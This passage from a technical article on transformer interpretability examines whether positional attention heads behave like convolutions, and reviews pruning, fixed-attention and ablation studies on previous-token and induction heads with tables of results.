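| 0, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | fades over about 50 tokens | weaker |
| 1 | fades slowly | seeks copies of the current token |
| 5 | nearly even over the whole text | seeks copies of the current token |
| 11 | nearly even over the whole text | role unclear |

Head 10 also favours copies, but spreads its attention fairly evenly over other tokens. Only heads 3, 4 and 7 have the short reach of a typical convolution. As the attending token moves through the text, head 7's kernel keeps nearly the same shape in the post's plots, so it also roughly meets the third condition. But the weights of all three heads vary considerably with the tokens, which fits their probable role of joining word pieces and recognising common phrases.

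The six broad heads do not concentrate on nearby tokens, but they come closer to a convolution in another way, because the denominator of the formula varies less. It sums content factors over many tokens, so unusual tokens largely average out. For independent tokens, averaging over 50 instead of 5 cuts the typical fluctuation by a factor of about three. If the denominator is nearly constant, each token's contribution depends on its identity and distance, but not on the other tokens nearby. The head then works like a wide lightweight convolution of vectors that have first been scaled according to the token. According to the post, treating the denominator as constant gives an error of at most 25% for ordinary prose in the worst heads, 6 and 8.

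The post also estimates kernels for deeper layers by averaging the keys at each position over about 500 texts. Local kernels are most common in the third and fourth layers, while many heads in the second layer act almost purely as fixed broad kernels. These results are less certain because vectors in deeper layers can carry positional information that depends on the text, such as the number of the current sentence.

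Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, found the same split between local heads and stable heads in a model they trained, which was the size of GPT-2 small. They selected the 36 of its 144 heads whose attention matrices varied least between texts. These heads put 19.0% of their attention on the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 40.7% for other heads in the same layers. Attention spread evenly over their 4,096-token texts would put about 8% there. So a head whose attention weights hardly depend on the text is not necessarily local.

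The measure favours diffuse heads because it adds up squared differences between weights, which are always small if a head divides its attention among a thousand tokens. But a perfect previous-token head would also score close to zero, so the measure does not exclude sharp positional heads.

### When an average looks positional

Averaging a head's attention over several texts can make the head look more like a convolution than it is. In *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers*, Thornton (2026) looked for heads that a fixed pattern might replace because their average attention depends only on the offset. Thornton averaged each head's attention matrix over four texts of 64 tokens, shifted its rows and columns together, and measured how much the matrix changed. A head counts as positional if its matrix changes less than half as much as a random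 matrix does.

| Model | Positional heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | 7 of 144 | 4.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 of 208 | 4.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 2 of 1,024 | 0.2% |
| BERT, smaller version | 11 of 144 | 7.6% |
| ModernBERT | 37 of 264 | 14.0% |

BERT and ModernBERT, the two models with the highest shares, attend in both directions. Thornton attributes the difference in shares to the causal mask, which breaks the symmetry between positions.

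In GPT-2's first layer, Thornton's positional heads are 1, 3, 4 and 5. Heads 3 and 4 are local, but heads 1 and 5 attend to copies of the current token, and head 1 has the best score in the model. In a text of 64 tokens, most tokens have few or no earlier copies, so the best match for a token is usually itself. Kamoda and colleagues found that head 1 attends mainly to the current token. Its average is a clean line at offset 0, although the head selects tokens by identity rather than position.

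A maximum-offset plot would show the same misleading peak at 0. Random tokens would not reveal the problem either, because random text contains even fewer repeats. Text with many repeated words would reveal it, because the head's attention would move to the copies.

The local head 7 and the six broad heads are missing from Thornton's list. When a head's kernel fades over 50 tokens, most tokens in a 64-token text have too few tokens before them to show the full pattern. The head's weights therefore change with position even if its kernel doesn't, and longer texts would give a fairer result.

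### Rotary models

RoPE makes the third condition much easier to meet, because position affects the scores only through the offset. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding 16, 64 or 256 to every position number in a text. In four models with RoPE, no score in any layer changed by more than 4.4 × 10⁻¹² times the largest score, which is rounding error. In four models with added position embeddings, the largest change in a first-layer score was between 0.42 and 1.19 times the largest score.

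The second result overstates how much the attention weights change. If a shift raises all the scores in a row equally, softmax cancels the increase. The term in GPT-2 that rises almost linearly with position behaves this way, so a local head can keep its pattern while its scores change a lot. Shifts can still reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that a shift of 256 positions lowered accuracy by up to 52 percentage points in models with added position embeddings, but changed it by at most 0.03 points in models with RoPE.

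RoPE doesn't guarantee that a head's whole pattern moves with the attending token. A sink stays at the start of the text, so its offset differs for every token. Li and colleagues therefore describe a head's fixed pattern with two lists: one with a number for each offset, which is all a convolution would need, and another with a number for each absolute position.

Gemma-7B's L0H7 is probably the closest match to a single term of a convolution, since it gives the previous token nearly all its attention in both documents and random text. The same layer has a head that attends to the current token, so two of its 16 heads together come close to a convolution of width 2. None of the three models that Cheng and colleagues examined has a comparable head at offset −2, so they lack the sharp heads at successive offsets that a wider convolution would need.

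A convolution gives no weight to tokens outside its window, but a head's attention also need not have a clear outer edge, because softmax never gives an available token a weight of exactly zero. If the weight followed a power law such as 1/distance, for example, offsets −11 to −100 would together receive about three-quarters as much attention as offsets −1 to −10.

### Differences that remain

A single head cannot compute the pattern −1, 2, −1 from the first example, because softmax weights are never negative and the head applies the same matrices to every token. Three heads in the same layer can compute it together, because each has its own matrices, which can reverse the sign.

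The matrices themselves are more restricted than in a convolution. A head in the smallest GPT-2 compresses a vector of 768 components to 64 and then expands it again, so the product W_V W_O has a rank of at most 64. A convolution's matrix can have a rank of 768. Twelve heads at the same offset could together reach full rank, but they would use up the entire layer on one neighbour. Cordonnier and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by giving every head value vectors as large as the layer's output. (Their paper gives the rank of the product as the difference between the two sizes, which must be a slip, since it cannot exceed the smaller one.)

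A head that attends to several offsets also applies the same value matrix to all of them. García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026) point out in *RoVE* that RoPE rotates queries and keys but not values, so a token sends the same information whatever its distance. They rotated the values too, then rotated the result back by the attending token's angle. This gives each offset its own matrix, but they are all rotations of one learned matrix, whereas a convolution can learn each matrix separately. In a model with 354 million parameters, the change lowered perplexity at the training length from 15.64 to 15.52 and raised a score for learning from examples in the prompt from 0.166 to 0.186. DeepSeek-V4 performs the same operation because its keys also serve as values, so their rotation has to be undone.

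Content can also override position, which never happens in a convolution. Suppose a head's positional kernel gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the three preceding tokens, nearest first. If the content part of the score is 2.3 higher for the furthest token than for the other two, that token's weight is multiplied by about ten relative to theirs before normalization. The weights become 0.32, 0.16 and 0.53, and the offset of the most-attended token changes from −1 to −3. This cannot happen when queries and keys are constant, which is why L0H7 in Gemma is much closer to a convolution than the local heads in GPT-2 are.

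### The comparison in the shuffled-text study

Ravishankar and colleagues describe their shuffled-word model's attention, even in the first layer, as "somewhat mimicking a convolutional window". They base this on the maximum-offset plots, where the largest weights tend to fall on adjacent tokens, so "window" fits well. The regular pattern in the model's position embeddings adds some support for the third condition.

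They did not test whether the attention weights stay the same when the tokens change. That test would distinguish a convolution from a head that merely finds its most relevant tokens nearby, such as the other pieces of a split word. They cite Cordonnier and colleagues for the comparison, but that work demonstrated the behaviour only in images. In their own smaller models, each layer has a single head with a single value matrix, so even fixed weights at offsets −1 and +1 would make it a lightweight convolution at most.

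## What positional heads contribute to the model's output

An attention weight's effect on a head's output depends on the vector it multiplies, and the effect of that output depends on how later layers use it. A head can therefore have a sharp peak at offset −1 and hardly influence the model's predictions. To find out what positional heads contribute, researchers have removed them or replaced them with fixed attention patterns, first in small translation models and later in language models.

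### Large weights on short vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output as a sum with one term for each attended token:

```
output for token i  =  Σⱼ aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)        f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

size of token j's term  =  aᵢⱼ ‖f(xⱼ)‖
```

Here b_V is a constant vector and the double bars stand for a vector's length. An offset count uses aᵢⱼ and ignores the length of f(xⱼ). In this invented example, the two measures disagree:

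| Attended token | Offset | Weight | Length of f(x) | Size of term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | −1 | **0.60** | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| a rare word | −4 | 0.25 | 4.0 | **1.00** |
| separator | +9 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

The largest weight is at −1, but the largest term comes from four tokens back.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured vector lengths in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. In an average head, the standard deviation of the length was 22% of the mean. In the most variable head, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. Frequent words tended to have short vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank (1 for the most common) and the length of its vector.

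For separators, attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the largest weights tended to fall on the shortest vectors. This supports the idea that attention to a separator has almost no effect. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

The most-attended token in a sharp positional head is fairly sure to contribute the most to the head's output. If the previous token has a weight of 0.9 and another token has the remaining 0.1, the other token's value vector must be more than nine times as long to contribute more. With weights of 0.45 and 0.35, a value vector 1.3 times as long is enough, and that difference is well within ordinary variation.

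An offset count could use the largest term instead of the largest weight. Kobayashi and colleagues made this change when they used cross-attention in a German–English translation model to match words between the two languages. In the best layer, the error rate fell from 29.8% to 25.0%. The size of a term is still an imperfect measure of its effect on the output, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel each other.

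Different weights can also give the same output. Suppose f(x) is a single number, equal to 1, 2 and 3 for three tokens. Weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 give an output of 1.9, and so do weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, although the most-attended token is different. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, prove that such alternatives exist whenever the text has at least two more tokens than the value vectors have components. For BERT, that means 66 tokens or more. Their proof guarantees a smaller range of alternatives as the weights become more concentrated, and possibly none when one token has all the weight, so the problem mainly affects diffuse heads.

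### Vectors that already mix many tokens

Brunner and colleagues measured how much the vectors in BERT mix information from different tokens. They used gradients to estimate how strongly each input token affects each vector, and scaled the results so that the shares for one vector sum to 100%. The token at the vector's own position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last.

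Suppose a head in layer 7 gives the previous position a weight of 0.9. If 14.4% of the vector at that position comes from the previous token, then only about 13% (0.9 × 14.4%) of what the head collects comes from that token through that position. This estimate is rough because the 14.4% is based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the vector is to a token rather than how much information it holds about the token.

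The mixing is less damaging than these percentages suggest. The inputs averaged 58 tokens, so an even share for each token would be 1.7%. After the last layer, the token at a vector's own position was still the largest single contributor in about 70% of cases, and a linear map could pick out the right token from the same input 93% of the time. Among the other tokens, the closest neighbours contributed most at every depth, although distant tokens gained influence in later layers. A late head at offset −1 therefore collects information from a wide stretch of text, with the largest shares usually coming from the previous token and its neighbours. In a causal model, that stretch can include only the previous token and those before it.

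### Pruning a translation model

Voita and colleagues estimated each encoder head's importance by tracing the model's predictions back through the network and dividing the credit among the heads. The heads that received the most credit were mostly positional. In the first layer, however, the head that attends to rare words received far more credit than any other.

They then tested this by pruning. They multiplied each head's output by a gate g, a number between 0 and 1, and added a penalty for open gates to the training loss:

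```
loss = translation error + λ · Σ_heads P(g ≠ 0)
```

Gradient descent cannot minimise the number of open gates directly, because that number changes in jumps. Voita and colleagues therefore drew each gate at random from a distribution that gives some probability to exactly 0 and exactly 1. The probability that a gate is open changes smoothly, so training can reduce it. A larger λ closes more gates. The researchers started from a trained model and kept the decoder fixed so that it could not compensate for the pruned heads. After training, almost every gate was fully open or fully closed.

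The researchers measured translation quality with BLEU, which here scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by 0.15 in the English–Russian model with 2.5 million training pairs, and removing 44 lowered it by 0.25 in the subtitle model.

Voita and colleagues' evidence on which heads survive pruning comes from the subtitle model. With 17 heads left, it still had positional heads, heads for each grammatical relation and the rare-word head. They conclude that pruning removes the specialised heads last. As they pruned further, some positional heads also began to follow grammatical relations. A surviving head may therefore function differently than it did in the full model, so we can't infer from its survival how much its original positional attention mattered.

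When Voita and colleagues put gates on every kind of attention, the encoder lost heads first and cross-attention kept the most. With 5 encoder heads, 9 decoder heads and 12 cross-attention heads left, the score fell from 29.6 to 28.9. A model trained from scratch with the same number of each kind scored 28.4, so the extra heads seem to help during training even if they can be removed afterward.

### Fixed patterns in place of learned heads

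If a head always attends to the previous token, a programmer can set its attention weights by hand. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, set the attention weights of seven of the eight heads in each encoder layer by hand and trained the rest of the model as usual. Three of these heads put all their weight on the previous, current or next token. The other four spread theirs over the earlier tokens, the later tokens, or the whole sentence with more weight towards its start or its end.

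The table gives BLEU scores for models with six encoder and six decoder layers:

| Translation | Training pairs | 8 learned heads | 7 fixed, 1 learned | 1 learned head only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → German | 11.5 million | 26.75 | 26.52 | 26.26 |
| German → English | 11.5 million | 34.10 | 33.50 | 32.91 |
| English → German | 2.9 million | 25.02 | 24.63 | 23.87 |
| German → English | 2.9 million | 30.99 | 30.61 | 30.17 |
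| German → English | 159,000 | 30.86 | 32.95 | 30.22 |
| English → Vietnamese | 133,000 | 29.85 | 31.05 | 28.67 |
| Vietnamese → English | 133,000 | 26.15 | 29.16 | 25.03 |
| Korean → English | 90,000 | 6.67 | 8.43 | 6.14 |

The fixed patterns lowered scores by 0.2 to 0.6 points when the model had millions of training pairs. They raised scores by 1.2 to 3.0 points when it had fewer than 160,000, presumably because a model can't learn good attention patterns from scratch with so little data. Raganato and colleagues also fixed the eighth head in four settings, which made little further difference.

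Replacement did more harm when the decoder was weak. With a single decoder layer, the German–English scores were significantly lower for four of the six encoder depths, and the largest drop was from 27.88 to 26.84. On a test of ambiguous German words, accuracy with a single decoder layer fell from 80.4% to 79.3%, and to 76.1% when the researchers also switched off the learned head. Choosing the right sense of a word often requires information from further away, which a head with fixed weights can't select.

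Raganato and colleagues also switched off one pattern at a time in all encoder layers of the finished models. These are the changes in BLEU for the models with 2.9 million training pairs and six decoder layers:

| Pattern switched off | English → German | German → English |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | −3.05 | −3.26 |
| Next token | −2.08 | −1.36 |
| Earlier tokens, from −2 back | −1.42 | −2.85 |
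| Later tokens, from +2 on | −0.47 | −0.66 |
| Current token | +0.12 | −0.04 |
| Learned head | −0.58 | −0.78 |

The previous token mattered most in both directions. The current-token head was useless, probably because each token's own vector passes to the next layer anyway. The losses overstate how much a model needs each pattern, because these models were trained with all the patterns and had no chance to adjust to removing one.

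You, Sun and Iyyer (2020), in *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, went further and fixed all self-attention in both the encoder and the decoder. Each of their heads has a bell-shaped window with weights of 0.054, 0.24, 0.40, 0.24 and 0.054. The encoder windows are centred on offsets −1 and +1, and the decoder windows on −1 and 0. In two further versions, they also fixed the cross-attention or kept only one learned cross-attention head in the whole model:

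| Translation | Training pairs | All learned | Self-attention fixed | Cross-attention fixed too | One learned cross-attention head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → German | 197,000 | 30.0 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 28.2 |
| German → English | 197,000 | 34.4 | 34.8 | 25.7 | 33.3 |
| English → Japanese | 223,000 | 20.9 | 20.7 | 10.6 | 18.5 |
| Japanese → English | 223,000 | 11.6 | 10.9 | 6.1 | 10.1 |
| English → Romanian | 612,000 | 33.0 | 32.9 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
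| Romanian → English | 612,000 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 26.2 | 31.7 |
| English → German | 4.5 million | 26.8 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| English → French | 10.5 million | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

Using fixed instead of learned self-attention changed the score by +0.4 to −1.2 points, with the largest loss on the largest data set. Fixing cross-attention as well lowered the score by 4.7 to 10.3 points compared with the fully learned model, as we would expect if the model has to find the matching source word wherever it is.

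When You and colleagues removed self-attention entirely from the English–Romanian model, however, the score fell from 33.0 to 27.0. The fixed windows recovered 5.9 of those 6 points, so this model can get nearly all the benefit of self-attention by applying fixed weights to neighbouring tokens. Heads that copied a single token's vector did almost as well as the bell-shaped windows, scoring 29.8 compared with 30.3 for English–German and 31.4 compared with 32.4 for English–Romanian.

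The feed-forward steps seem to make up for some of the flexibility lost with fixed windows. Removing them from a four-layer model lowered the score by 1.8 points with learned self-attention and by 3.2 with fixed windows. The fixed-window models also fell further behind on subject-verb agreement as the distance between subject and verb grew.

These results hold for models with five or six encoder layers, sentences of about 30 tokens and a decoder with learned attention over the whole source text. A large language model has no separate source text, and its self-attention must also retrieve names, facts and instructions from thousands of tokens back. Neither study tested whether fixed heads could do that.

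### How a previous-token head helps to continue a repetition

The best-understood use of a previous-token head in language models is as the first half of an induction circuit. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes how the two heads in this circuit continue a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a text has "Ada" at position 10, "Lovelace" at position 11 and "Ada" again at position 50, and each name is one token.

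1. At position 11, a previous-token head attends to position 10 and adds information about "Ada" to the vector for "Lovelace".
2. In a later layer, an induction head computes the key for position 11 from this vector. The key now indicates that the token before it was "Ada".
3. At position 50, the induction head's query looks for tokens that follow "Ada". It matches the key at position 11, which receives most of the attention.
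4. The induction head copies information about "Lovelace" to position 50 and so makes "Lovelace" a more likely next token.

The induction head has an offset of −39 here, but its offset would be different in another text. The previous-token head must have an offset of −1. If it attended two tokens back, information about "Ada" would reach the token after "Lovelace", and the circuit would predict that token instead of "Lovelace".

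The circuit needs two layers, because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output. Olsson and colleagues tested this requirement by building the shift into the keys:

```
new key at j = s · (key at j) + (1 − s) · (key at j − 1)
```

Each head learned its own value of s between 0 and 1. The measure of in-context learning was the fall in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. One-layer models hardly improved over that stretch with ordinary keys, but they did improve with the modified keys. Deeper models with the modified keys acquired the ability earlier in training. This is good evidence that the circuit needs information about the previous token in the keys, whether a head or some other mechanism supplies it.

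GPT-2 seems to have a second mechanism that doesn't need a previous-token head. One head attends to the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies its position embedding. A later head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. Models with RoPE can't use this mechanism because they have no position embeddings to copy.

### Removing heads from language models

Olsson and colleagues removed individual heads from small models and found that, in those without feed-forward layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. They did not run this test on their full-scale models, and the experiments did not establish how much in-context learning depends on previous-token heads.

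Xu removed the strongest previous-token heads from Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Each of the 2,000 test sequences contained a random pair of tokens, then some filler, then the first token of the pair again. The model had to predict the second token of the pair.

| Model | Previous-token heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05% | 0.00% |
| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00% | 0.00% |
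| OLMoE | 8 | 4.80% | 0.30% |

The effect is in the direction expected from the circuit, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. OLMo's 1% is only 20 correct answers. The control results, for random heads from the same layers, match those in Xu's separate test of induction heads to the last digit. That test removed only three or four heads, mostly from other layers, so the figures can't be proper controls for both tests. In OLMo and OLMoE, the set of previous-token heads includes some of the induction heads.

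Removing random heads has unpredictable effects. In a related test on Pythia 1B, the intact model scored 4.05%, and removing each of nine random sets of heads gave accuracies from 0.65% to 36.05%. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, a 2026 study of four larger models, also found that removing random heads often made the correct continuation more likely. A fall to exactly zero in Pythia is still lower than any of the nine random results, but a repeat with proper controls and a task the models can usually do would be far more convincing.

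Individual previous-token heads may be easy to replace. Xu studied a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters and a baseline accuracy of 16.1%. Removing any one of three previous-token heads lowered accuracy by at most 1 percentage point, while removing one of the main induction heads lowered it by 5 to 10 points.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a larger model, Gemma-2 9B, on a task that requires more than copying. The prompt gives sums whose answers are all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and the model normally continues the pattern. Removing its previous-token heads made it return almost completely to ordinary addition. Several of the examined heads are in layers 29 to 38 of 42, which is further evidence that late previous-token heads can affect the model's output.

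Two pairs of these heads had opposing effects on the model's answers, although an offset count would put all four in the same category.

Previous-token heads can affect the output through induction only to the extent that the model relies on induction, which varies. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing every induction head reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

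*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five strongest induction heads eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit models get from seeing a block of tokens twice. The smallest loss was in GPT-2-large, where other heads apparently compensate.

Repetition also depends on parts of the model other than attention. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that in the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, removing the strongest induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while removing the feed-forward step in the same layer lowered it by 2.16.

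Tasks that depend on meaning rely less on exact repetition, at least in some models. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports that removing token-copying heads left Llama-2-7B equally good at giving synonyms but made Pythia-6.9B worse at synonyms, antonyms and translation. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Removing function-vector heads did more damage to learning a task from a few examples, while removing induction heads did more damage to predicting later tokens in a text.

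All these tests removed the second half of the circuit, so they set a limit only on how much previous-token heads contribute through induction. The same heads may have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word.

### Fixed offsets and faster processing

If a head attends only at known offsets, the model can skip computing the other scores. In a text of 100,000 tokens, a causal head normally computes about 5 billion scores. If it attended only at ten fixed offsets and to the first four tokens, it would need about 1.4 million, or 0.03% as many. Cheng and colleagues cite five methods from 2024 and 2025 that use slash patterns to speed up long inputs.

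The gain can be smaller on short inputs, such as sentences for translation. You et al. found that fixed self-attention raised the speed of their English–Romanian model from 26.8 to 28.4 sentences per second, a gain of 6%. Removing self-attention gained only 12%, because other parts of the model, mainly the feed-forward steps, take up most of the time. The possible gain is much larger for long inputs, because the number of attention scores grows with the square of the text's length and the feed-forward work grows only in proportion to it. We can't infer how much larger from the 6% figure.

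The loss in accuracy depends on how much attention falls outside the chosen offsets. Keeping only offset −1 would discard about 10% of the weight in Gemma-7B's L0H7 but 44% in L0H2, Llama-3-8B's strongest previous-token head. If a head gives 0.55 of its attention to an attention sink and 0.45 to the previous token, dropping the sink before the softmax more than doubles the previous token's contribution to the output. A fast method therefore has to keep the sink's score in the softmax, even if the sink's value vector is so short that it adds almost nothing to the output.
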